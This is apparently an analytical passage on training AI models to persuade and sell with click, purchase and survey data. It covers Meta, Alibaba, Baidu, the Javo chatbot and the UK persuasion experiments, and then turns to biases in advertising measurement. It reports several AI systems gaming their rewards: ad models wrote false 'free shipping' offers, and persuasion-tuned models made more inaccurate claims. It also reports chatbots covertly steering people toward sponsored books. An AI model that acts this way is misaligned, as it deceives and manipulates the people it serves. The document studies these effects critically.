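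Chen and colleagues trained the language model directly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winning title more probable and the losing one less probable, relative to the starting model. They didn't train a separate reward model, because they considered click data too delayed and noisy for one.

The researchers then compared several methods on a million new products. Titles from a model with a simple prompt got 9.8% fewer clicks per impression than the human titles. Imitating a successful title reduced the shortfall to 0.6%. Training on the best candidate for each product raised clicks per impression 0.9% above the human titles, ordinary DPO raised them 3.5%, and DPO with the extra weights raised them 4.8%. All the trained versions used the same live results, so the training method made a large difference. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well a platform's models will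 learn from clicks just by knowing how many it records.

When Alibaba deployed the system at full traffic, its titles brought in 1.1% more clicks and 1.0% more revenue per thousand impressions than human titles. The 4.8% gain in the test may have depended on the products tested or on the novelty of the titles, so the full-traffic figures are a better guide to the system's value to Alibaba.

Email marketers can run cleaner experiments than either company, because the sender randomly assigns messages to recipients and no delivery system alters who sees which one. *Causal Alignment* (2024), by Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra, combines language models with A/B tests in email marketing. Jiang and colleagues cite it among field experiments on a few thousand participants, so it is one of the smaller studies of real outcomes.

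### What repeated rounds would add

Chen and colleagues collected live reactions once and then trained a model on them. A continuous system would show users the trained model's new texts, add the results to the records, and train again. Jiang and colleagues suggest this to improve AdLlama and expect it to help the model keep up with trends.

Repeated rounds would also limit one kind of over-optimisation. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to ads that repeat the product's name four times, because no such ad appeared in its training data. Offline, the language model will write more and more of these ads, and nothing will correct it. If the ads go out to users and nobody clicks, the next reward model will have thousands of examples showing that they don't work. Repeated rounds can't correct a false promise that attracts clicks, however, because the new data would show that it works.

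A system that always shows the texts it rates highest collects little new information in each round. Suppose a reward model predicts a click-through rate of 3.3% for texts that mention a price and 3.0% for texts that tell a short story, but it was trained on only a few stories, and the true rate for stories is 3.5%. A system that follows these predictions will keep showing texts that mention a price and won't collect the data needed to correct the error. Exploration means deliberately showing some texts that the model rates lower. With 100,000 impressions spread over 50 stories, the estimated rate for stories would be accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, if the stories are similar, which is enough to reveal the error.

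Exploration means that some users see worse ads, but Alibaba's experience suggests that the loss in clicks can be very small. In the early live test, the candidate titles got 0.46% fewer clicks per impression than the human ones. The test and its copy together ran on a tenth of the traffic, so the site lost at most about one click in 2,000. Titles written from a simple prompt would have lost around twenty times as many clicks, so a company needs a fairly good model before it can explore with so small a loss.

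A large platform could in principle repeat a two-week test about 25 times a year. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has published results from a second round, so it is unknown how much later rounds would improve a model. Most of the gains may come in the first round, or they may continue as better models produce texts that nobody had thought to try.

### What is known about training on purchases

Baidu, the Chinese search company, has published the clearest example of an ad-writing model trained with conversions in its reward. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 400,000 search ads and an 8-billion-parameter model. Its reward combines predicted conversions per impression, which may include actions other than sales, with scores for quality and variety. The predictor was trained on clicks and conversions together, the usual way to handle scarce purchase data. The language model is therefore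 trained on estimates of what people will do.

In a live test, the system produced 9.2% more conversions per impression than Baidu's older ad-writing model. A simpler system, trained to imitate selected ads, had produced 5.3% more than the same model, so reinforcement learning with the full reward added about 3.7% over the simpler system. By the sample-size rule, confirming a 9.2% gain takes roughly 1,900 conversions per system, which a large search engine can collect easily.

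The researchers also trained versions with different rewards and compared them at the same point in training:

| Rewards in use | Predicted conversions per impression | Variety | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| The above plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| The above plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| The above plus accuracy, relevance and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
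| All of these, with some penalties tied to specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, but the texts became repetitive and less accurate. When the reward also covered variety and accuracy, less than a quarter of the gain remained. Wang and colleagues at Baidu observe that extra rewards slow progress on conversions, so longer training might recover some of the lost gain. Still, this resembles Microsoft's experience with "free" and "official". Rewarding conversions instead of clicks did not stop the model from raising its score with worse texts, at least when the conversions were only predicted.

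A sales chatbot called Javo comes closer to the conversational persuasion that laboratories study. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that the company behind it trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 4.6 million commercial conversations, of which 17.4% had a recorded outcome. The model first learned to imitate the seller's side, then learned from 190,000 pairs of seller messages sent at similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before a purchase or a step towards one, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left.

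Between May and September 2026, the company randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different versions of the sites. Among visitors who wrote to a chatbot, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher than that of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2, which had the same interface and tools. If this result is right, it is the strongest evidence so far that training on commercial conversations makes a chatbot better at selling.

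The results call for caution because Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, is the only author, and claims no independent statistical review or study registration. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo reportedly raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot and by 16.9% compared with GPT-5.2, which would mean that adding GPT-5.2 to a site reduced its revenue by about 6%. The two chatbots looked identical until a visitor wrote to them, and only 8% of visitors did, so those visitors would have to account for the entire 16.9% difference. Tannenbaum had forecast a difference of 1% to 4%.

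Even if the results hold up, they don't isolate the value of outcome data. In tests with simulated customers, the base model scored 5.73 out of 10, imitation alone raised this to 6.51, and adding the preference pairs raised it to 7.13. More than half of the improvement came from imitating sellers, which requires no data on who bought what. The websites ran only the final version, which scored 7.01 after extra training to respect store policies, so the contribution of the pairs to real sales is unknown.

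A company with abundant purchase records may also train its model on a different reward. Taobao, one of the largest shopping sites in the world, has a shopping assistant that answers more than 100,000 queries a day. *E-GenRM* (2026) describes further training of this assistant with a reward model that judges its responses. The paper reports a 14-day live test in which the rate of effective assistance rose by 1.4 percentage points and satisfaction by 2.3 points, neither of which measures sales.

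Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* that ads placed inside a chatbot's answers have produced no public click data, so they simulated clicks instead. A language model rated each ad on six features, such as relevance and urgency, and a formula combined the ratings with the personality traits of 30 imaginary users to estimate how likely they were to click. The researchers trained a smaller model to predict these estimates and suggest using its predictions as a reward when training models to write ads. Five human judges agreed with the smaller model's choice between two ads 86% of the time. This shows that its preferences are reasonable, but not that they match real clicks.

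Companies may have data that they haven't made public. Any company that runs ads in a chatbot can record which answers lead to clicks, and advertisers can report the sales, as they do for search ads. The company could then use methods published by Meta, Alibaba and Baidu to turn those records into training data. One could infer from these incentives and methods that a major chatbot already learns from its users' purchases, but none of the work described here documents it.

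## What laboratories achieve with far fewer observations

Meta trained its reward model on texts with at least 11 billion impressions in total, and the resulting ad-writing model raised the click-through rate by 6.7%. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, and it made one small open model about 50% more persuasive. These gains are on different measures, so we can't tell from them which data is better. But the second is large enough to suggest that a laboratory study may be able to match a platform's signal.

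### What made the chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the UK experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 to find out which features of an AI system make it persuasive. They used 707 political issues, balanced between left and right, and 19 language models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, then among the most advanced. They randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which persuasion strategy it followed and whether it received information about the participant. Because they randomized each of these separately, one conversation counted towards several comparisons, so they needed far fewer conversations than if they had tested one change at a time.

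| Change to the system | Gain in attitude effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Imitating 9,270 highly persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, within the range of chance |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
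| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which each company had trained in its own way, size made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them most likely comes from OpenAI's later training, and outsiders can't see what data OpenAI used for it.

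Personalisation added less than a point with every method the researchers tried. One method gave the reward model nine facts about each participant, such as age and party, along with the participant's own explanation of their view. Burtell and Woodside expected personal data to give its holders an advantage, and the small effect weakens that argument for platforms. But a platform knows much more than nine facts about its users, and the experiments don't show what years of browsing and purchases would add.

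### How survey answers trained a reward model

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations from their first experiment to create a reward model. It predicts how far a participant's opinion will move, based on the conversation so far. In the second and third experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

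Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model only to choose between replies, whereas Meta used its reward model to change the persuading model itself. Choosing between replies limits both the possible gain and the possible damage. A reply that the persuading model would write once in a thousand attempts has only about a 1% chance of being among 12 candidates. The system therefore can't move far towards strange texts that the reward model overrates, as AdLlama did after too much training.

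This method raised the attitude effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The researchers think their procedure understates what a reward model can do, because the reward model had to choose among replies that all followed the same persuasion strategy. Commercial models gained nothing in the second experiment and 0.8 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

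The data was also cheap by industry standards. The 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid in their later study of expert persuaders.

### Why a small sample can be enough

Before anyone trains a language model to persuade, it has learned from vast amounts of text, including speeches, sales copy and arguments between strangers. It can tell a moving story or list ten statistics on request. Since it can already use these techniques, developers need outcome data only to find out which of them works best, and that takes far fewer observations than teaching a model to write.

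The eight strategies in the UK experiments illustrate this. They included storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, beating the runner-up by about 0.9 points. With 1,200 conversations per strategy, or 9,600 in all, the best strategy would outscore the runner-up about 87% of the time, assuming ratings vary as much as in the earlier examples. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, so a developer who relied on theory might have chosen a less persuasive strategy.

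Other results fit the same explanation. Larger models persuaded better without any training on persuasion data, and the reward model helped least where the candidate replies were most alike. Once the researchers knew which instruction worked, adding it helped about as much as the reward model helped the open models.

The reason imitation failed is less clear. The models may already have been able to write conversations like the successful ones they copied. Random error could also explain the failure. A participant who moved 40 points may just have been easy to persuade, and a model that imitates the conversation copies everything the chatbot wrote, whether or not it helped. The reward model compares conversations that worked with ones that didn't, so more of the random error averages out.

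Selection can make AI considerably more persuasive without further training. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, strategy and training was predicted to be the most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

However, selection can't find a technique that the model would almost never use. If there are powerful forms of persuasion that nobody has written down, a platform running many rounds of reinforcement learning on billions of impressions would have a better chance of discovering them. The UK experiments give little sign of such techniques. Making more factual claims is a familiar method, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Persuasiveness rose by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

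The reward model for attitude change also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly double the average. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Whatever the cause, the problem resembles Microsoft's false offers of free shipping, so training on survey answers instead of clicks does not avoid it.

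### Testing the same strategy against experts

A laboratory finding is more useful if it still holds for new models and new opponents. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave several newer models the facts-and-evidence instruction and compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, for an average of eight hours. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another of the study's experiments, an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

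In the same study, the AI normally wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to depend on having room for a lot of information, which a one-line ad lacks. What a laboratory learns about persuading people in long conversations may therefore be of little use to a company that writes headlines.

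### A laboratory study of product choice

Laboratories can also study commercial choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

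One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
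| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of a participant's suspected promotions that were actually sponsored books. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Even when the chatbot was instructed to persuade and had no instructions to hide it, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. The labels and the warning made no statistically clear difference to what people chose.

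The researchers gave the chatbots an instruction but no records of past purchases. By the sample-size rule, about 26 people per group would be enough to detect the difference between 22.4% and 61.2%. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but they succeeded most often in conversations where they added caveats to the other books or described them flatly.

These results are less impressive as evidence about sales. After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1, and more than 60% of every group did, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. People who would rather have a dollar than the book probably don't care much which book they get, so they should be easy to steer. The search page is also a weak comparison, because its 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

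The share of people who kept their book did not differ clearly between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots convinced people, since the people who were steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But the researchers had also predicted that talking to a chatbot would lead more people to keep their books, and it didn't. The chatbots changed which book people chose without making them want a book more. That would benefit a publisher paying for promotion, but not a bookshop hoping to sell more books overall. The researchers also note that they tested only e-books, in one session, in a setting simpler than real shopping.

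### Replacing people with simulated listeners

A developer with neither a platform nor a research budget can use language models as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another with 8 billion, which was left unchanged. They took about 2,700 cases from existing collections of debates and arguments. In each case, the speaker writes a message about a claim and the listener picks one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The reward is the final position's value to the speaker, minus the value the speaker could expect from the listener's initial beliefs.

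This set-up draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a speaker influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. The theory predicts that revealing only some of the information often persuades better than revealing all of it.

In three-round conversations, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 on the seven-point scale. The improvement carried over to two listeners that played no part in the training. The trained speaker moved a Mistral model by 1.67 instead of 1.34, and a Qwen model by 0.86 instead of 0.80.

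A bigger problem is that the simulation can't show which listener behaves more like a person. Before training, the same speaker moved the Mistral listener more than six times as far as the Llama listener. Cheng and You had 45 people judge a simulated listener's reactions in 149 transcripts, and the judges found them broadly reasonable. But the researchers did not test whether their trained model persuades people, and they mention earlier research in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgments poorly.

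Simulated listeners can react to millions of messages for little money, so they may help discard weak drafts before a test with people. Relying on them alone is risky, because the AI being trained will learn to exploit any systematic error they make, such as overrating confident statistics.

### Paid attention and the wish to please

Paid participants have set time aside for a study and have few distractions. Those in the UK experiments usually kept talking well past the minimum required for payment, so the conversations seem to have interested them. But someone scrolling through a phone on a bus might not answer the chatbot's first message.

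Some laboratory measures also bear little resemblance to what customers do. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-generated ads with human-made ones in a study of 800 people, who chose the AI ads 59.1% of the time. This is clear evidence of which ads people like, but it doesn't establish which ads they would notice or whether they would buy anything.

Participants may also give a higher second rating out of politeness, since after nine minutes of arguments they can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. A control group doesn't remove this error, because its members heard no arguments and so don't have this reason to raise their ratings.

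There is some evidence that politeness isn't the main cause of the effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot persuaded people much less when they knew it was trying to, which suggests that people are more inclined to resist persuasion than to go along with it to be polite. This test is imperfect because knowing a chatbot's goal differs from knowing what researchers want. The book experiment is more convincing because most participants didn't realise they were being steered.

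### Why published effects shrink at scale

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied whether nudges work as well in large government programmes as in published studies. Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. The study compared trials in academic journals with 126 trials involving 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the US. On average, nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

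DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. That leaves little of the gap for artificial conditions to explain.

Suppose a message truly moves opinion by 3 points and many laboratories test it with 100 people per group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, a difference must be at least about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Only about 18% of the studies will produce one that large, and their average estimated effect will be about 7 points. If journals publish only these studies, readers will think the message is more than twice as persuasive as it is. With 6,400 people per group, nearly every study would be significant and the published average would be about right.

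AI persuasion studies with a few hundred participants are therefore more likely to overestimate effects than the very large UK experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also registered their plans in advance and reported what didn't work, such as imitation.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but people who worked with nudges were almost exactly right. This modestly favours the platforms, since regularly seeing results at scale seems to give people realistic expectations.

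### What campaigns learn from survey tests

Many political campaigns use survey experiments to find out which messages work. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The experiments covered 617 video ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The researchers had every experiment of this kind in the company's records, so selective publication can't have inflated the averages.

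The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the standard deviations of individual ads' true effects as 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, correcting the first from 1.5. Ads are therefore commonly 50% better or worse than average. Campaigns typically tested each ad on a few hundred people, too few to rank similar ads reliably. Even so, simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a campaign could do best by spending more than 10% of its media budget on experiments.

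The researchers also checked whether features such as an ad's tone, its use of facts or the emotions it appealed to could predict its effect. These features predicted little, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, so laboratory studies that test only a handful of messages may not support a general rule. The UK experiments covered hundreds of issues, but all in one country within six months. A platform's daily records can show when a technique stops working, while laboratory researchers have to recruit people again to find out.

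Survey effects can also be far larger than effects on real voters. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the researchers estimated that an ad's effect was about 100 times larger in a survey than in the field (1.51 points compared with 0.015). Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in US general elections almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of people.

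A factor of 100 matters a great deal when a laboratory study is used to forecast votes or sales. It matters less for training a model, because a reward model mainly needs to rank messages, and the ranking stays the same if every effect shrinks by the same proportion. But some effects probably shrink more than others. An ad that makes its argument slowly may do better than one with a striking first second when people are paid to watch both, but worse when they can look away. A developer who relies on survey rankings should test at least a sample of them in the setting where the messages will run.

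### What safety evaluations would miss

Safety evaluations also try to measure how well AI systems influence people. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk by Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, describes five methods: checking whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone, having it talk at length with a simulated user, asking experts to provoke bad behaviour, studying logs of real conversations, and running randomised experiments with people.

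Gausen says the refusal checks and simulated conversations are the most common because testers can repeat them regularly. These methods can show that a model writes persuasive arguments, but not how many people would change their minds, which depends on who the people are, what they already think and how long they talk to the model. Her team therefore considers randomised experiments the best method.

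A model's persuasiveness rating can go out of date when the model is updated under the same name. Cheng and You mention that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasive abilities a "medium" risk in 2024. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

If platforms do have a better training signal, this problem becomes more serious. A company could take a model that has passed its safety tests and train it further on its own outcome log. To learn what the training had added, testers would have to examine the new version in the format customers see. A survey on political opinions might show no change even if the model had become much better at selling insurance.

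Small gains, such as a 1% rise in clicks, would be especially hard to detect without the platform's own test results, which outside evaluators would need the company's permission to see.

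## Checking whether the message caused the outcome

Laboratory studies randomly assign who sees the persuasive message. Platforms earn more when people respond to ads, so they show each ad to the people most likely to respond, many of whom would have acted without it. An outcome log therefore mixes the effect of the ads with the effect of the platform's targeting.

### A thousand extra sales that look like ten thousand

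Suppose a shop wants to reach two million people but can only afford to show its ad to half of them. The platform shows it to the million people it predicts are most likely to buy. Of the people who see the ad, 1.0% buy something, compared with 0.2% of those who don't see it. The ad seems to have raised the purchase rate by 0.8 percentage points.

But the platform picked people who were already interested in the shop's products, and 0.9% of them would have bought anyway, so the ad added only 0.1 percentage points. If the ads cost £20,000 and the shop makes £10 on each sale, the choice of method determines whether the campaign appears to make or lose money.

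| Method | Sales credited to the ad | Profit after paying for the ads |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution that credits every buyer who saw the ad | 10,000 | £80,000 |
| Comparison with people who didn't see the ad | 8,000 | £60,000 |
| Comparison with what the same people would have done | 1,000 | −£10,000 |

A model trained on this log to predict sales would have the same problem. Nine in ten of the purchases in the log would have happened without the ad, so they provide information about the customers but not about the message.

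### How the audience gets skewed, and how a holdout corrects it

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, give three reasons why people who see an ad on Facebook differ from people who don't. Someone on holiday may miss the ad because they don't open Facebook, and they are also less likely to shop online. The delivery system learns during a campaign which kinds of users respond, and raises the advertiser's bids for them. Advertisers also compete for each impression in an auction, so if a rival bids heavily for mothers, fewer mothers will see the ad.

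These differences usually make an ad look better than it is, but they can also make it look worse. For example, a campaign that Facebook optimises for clicks may reach what the researchers call "clicky users", who click on many ads but may be less likely to buy.

Facebook's remedy is a lift test, which randomly sets aside a control group, or holdout, before the campaign starts. When the ad wins an auction for someone in that group, the system blocks it and shows the runner-up instead. Bidding works the same way for both groups, so the control group contains the same mix of people and sees what it would have seen without the campaign.

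In one of the 15 tests that Gordon and colleagues analysed, a retailer ran ads for two weeks in a study of 25.5 million people, with 30% of them in the control group. Only 37% of the test group saw the ad. Those who did bought at a rate of 0.079%, compared with 0.025% for those who didn't, so the ad appears to have more than tripled purchases. (The researchers multiplied all the rates by an undisclosed number to protect the advertisers, which leaves the ratios unchanged.)

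The random split gives a smaller effect. The whole test group bought at a rate of 0.045% and the control group at 0.033%. Only the people who saw the ad can account for that gap of 0.012 percentage points, so the researchers divided it by 37%, the share of the test group who saw the ad. This gives an average effect of about 0.033 points among those people. Without the ad, they would have bought at about 0.046%, nearly twice the rate of the people in the test group who didn't see it. The ad raised their purchases by 73%, while the simple comparison implies 216%.

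### Why better statistics don't repair the log

An advertiser with no control group can try to correct for these differences by comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. For the 15 campaigns, Gordon and colleagues matched users on age, gender, type of phone, number of friends, Facebook activity and census figures for their neighbourhood. In half the campaigns, every method they tried missed the true percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three. Most of the errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates.

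Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely the person was to respond. They tried two methods. The first, matching, groups people by their estimated chance of seeing the ad and compares purchases within each group. The second, double machine learning, trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then checks whether the two models' errors are related.

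| Outcome | Median increase in randomised tests | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method's estimate was nearly five times the true figure. Both methods had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, probably because fewer new customers would have bought anyway.

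The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook decides who sees an ad in a separate auction for each impression, using information that changes from moment to moment. To correct for that selection, an analyst would need to know each person's chance of being in an auction for the ad, and the ad's chance of winning it and then appearing. Platforms typically don't keep those details because there are too many auctions, and Facebook alone probably runs billions a day. The researchers mention one method, Tunuguntla's, that did recover the result of a randomised test, but he had built his own bidding system and could record every bid.

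Moakler works at Meta, which benefits if advertisers conclude that they need its lift tests. But the results also show that ads cause far fewer sales than the usual methods suggest, which doesn't help Meta sell ads. Few organisations have richer records than Facebook, so a shop that estimates the effect of its ads from its own sales log will probably do worse.

### What eBay learned by switching its ads off

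The same problem is extreme for search ads, because people often search for things they have already decided to buy. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran large field experiments at eBay to measure the effect of its search ads.

eBay had been buying ads that appeared when people typed its own name into a search engine. When it stopped buying them on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary link to eBay in the search results. The ads had no measurable short-term benefit. They had plenty of clicks, and plenty of sales followed, so a reward model trained on that log could have concluded that "eBay" is one of the most persuasive words in advertising.

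In a random selection of regions, eBay switched off its ads for searches that didn't include the company's name. The ads persuaded new and occasional customers to buy more. But most of the money went on clicks from regular customers, who would have bought the same amount anyway, and on average eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. A new, unknown shop might get much better results, since all its customers are new.

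### When a randomised test is too small

Randomisation removes the bias but not the chance variation. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 randomised campaigns by large American retailers and financial firms, which cost $2.8 million in total. They estimated each campaign's return on investment, which is the profit the ads generated minus their cost, as a percentage of the cost. The median confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign with an estimated return of 20% might have lost 30% of its budget or earned 70%.

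*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the study, works through an example of a typical retail campaign. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so a 25% return requires an extra 35 cents of sales per person. During the campaign, the average person spends $7 at the shop, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. By the sample-size rule, showing that such a campaign increased sales requires about 735,000 people per group. Distinguishing the 25% return from breaking even requires about 18 million people per group, because the difference in sales is only 7 cents per person.

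Only three of the real campaigns were big enough to reliably distinguish a return of 50% from breaking even, and none could reliably distinguish a return of 10% from breaking even.

Lewis and Rao also describe how targeting can overwhelm such small effects. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale brings $30 in profit, the ad breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if targeted people start out 10% more likely to buy, the difference due to targeting is 600 times the effect of the ad. That is correct only if 10% means ten percentage points, a far larger gap than light targeting would produce. If 1.0% of ordinary people and 1.1% of targeted people would buy without the ad, the difference is about six times the ad's effect, which is still more than enough to ruin a comparison.

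The noise in sales is mainly a problem for an advertiser judging a single campaign. A platform can train one model on thousands of campaigns, which averages out much of the random error but not the bias from targeting.

Purchases are also difficult to use because the median ad in the 663 Facebook experiments raised them by only 5%. If one text raises purchases by 5% and another is 6.7% more effective, the second raises them by about 5.3%, so total purchases among the people who see it will be only about 0.3% higher than among those who see the first. If the platform counts everything those people buy from the advertiser, detecting that difference takes roughly 1.6 million purchases per text. The earlier estimate of about 3,560 assumed that a better text raises all the recorded purchases by 6.7%, which is reasonable only if the ad caused nearly all of them.

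Clicks don't have this difficulty, since nobody can click on an ad that never appeared. This advantage is separate from how common clicks are. Every click is at least a response to the ad, though that doesn't make clicks a good measure of persuasion.

### Two texts, two audiences

Meta trained AdLlama on comparisons between two texts for the same ad. The platform tends to show ads to people who click often, but this biases the comparison only if the two texts reach different kinds of people.

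Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery and point out that it can happen even in a platform's own A/B tests. The platform may randomly divide its users into two comparable groups, one for each ad, but its delivery system then chooses which people in each group see the ad. It may choose differently for different ads, so the people who see one ad may not be comparable to the people who see the other.

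In a hypothetical example, a shoe shop tests ad text about comfort against ad text about a discount. The audience includes frequent clickers and people who rarely click. The discount text resembles past ads that did well with frequent clickers, so the delivery system shows it to more of these people.

| Text | Click rate, frequent clickers | Click rate, everyone else | Frequent clickers among viewers | Overall click rate |
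|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 5.0% | 1.2% | 40% | 2.72% |
| Discount | 4.8% | 1.0% | 60% | 3.28% |

The comfort text does better with both kinds of people, yet the discount text gets 21% more clicks per impression. The shop may be right to go by the overall click rate, since it wants to know which ad will do better on that platform with that delivery system. But anyone who used that rate to judge which words are more persuasive would pick the wrong text.

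Jiang and colleagues took their training pairs from a Meta tool that they say "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging text. They attribute any difference in click-through rate within a pair to the text. That is valid only if the tool showed both texts to similar people, which they don't report checking.

A small imbalance between audiences could produce a relative difference in click rates of 6.7%, the size of AdLlama's eventual gain. If frequent clickers click 5% of the time and everyone else 1%, two equally good texts would differ by that much when frequent clickers make up 52.4% of one audience and 47.6% of the other. Imbalances unrelated to the wording would add only random noise to the labels, but a delivery system that predicts clicks partly from the wording will show similar texts to similar people every time. The reward model would then learn to favour wording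 that the system shows to frequent clickers, whether or not the wording affects anyone who reads it.

Optimisation can also distort the figures for individual texts. If a system stops showing texts that start badly, a text that started badly by chance is left with a recorded click-through rate that is too low. Meta's minimum of 2,000 impressions limits this error, because texts that the system drops very early don't enter the training data.

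Sales conversations raise a similar problem for the chatbot Javo, which learned to prefer messages that came before purchases. A seller is more likely to write "Would you like express delivery?" to a customer who has already chosen a product. That message often precedes a sale, but sending it to someone who has just arrived won't make them buy. Pairing messages from similar points in different conversations only reduces the problem, because two customers at the same point may differ in how much they want the product.

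### The dispute over personality-matched ads

Researchers have argued about divergent delivery in one of the best-known studies of online persuasion. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, describes three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook doesn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people whose "likes" on the site are associated with traits such as extraversion. For a beauty retailer, they wrote lively ads for extraverts and quieter ones for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

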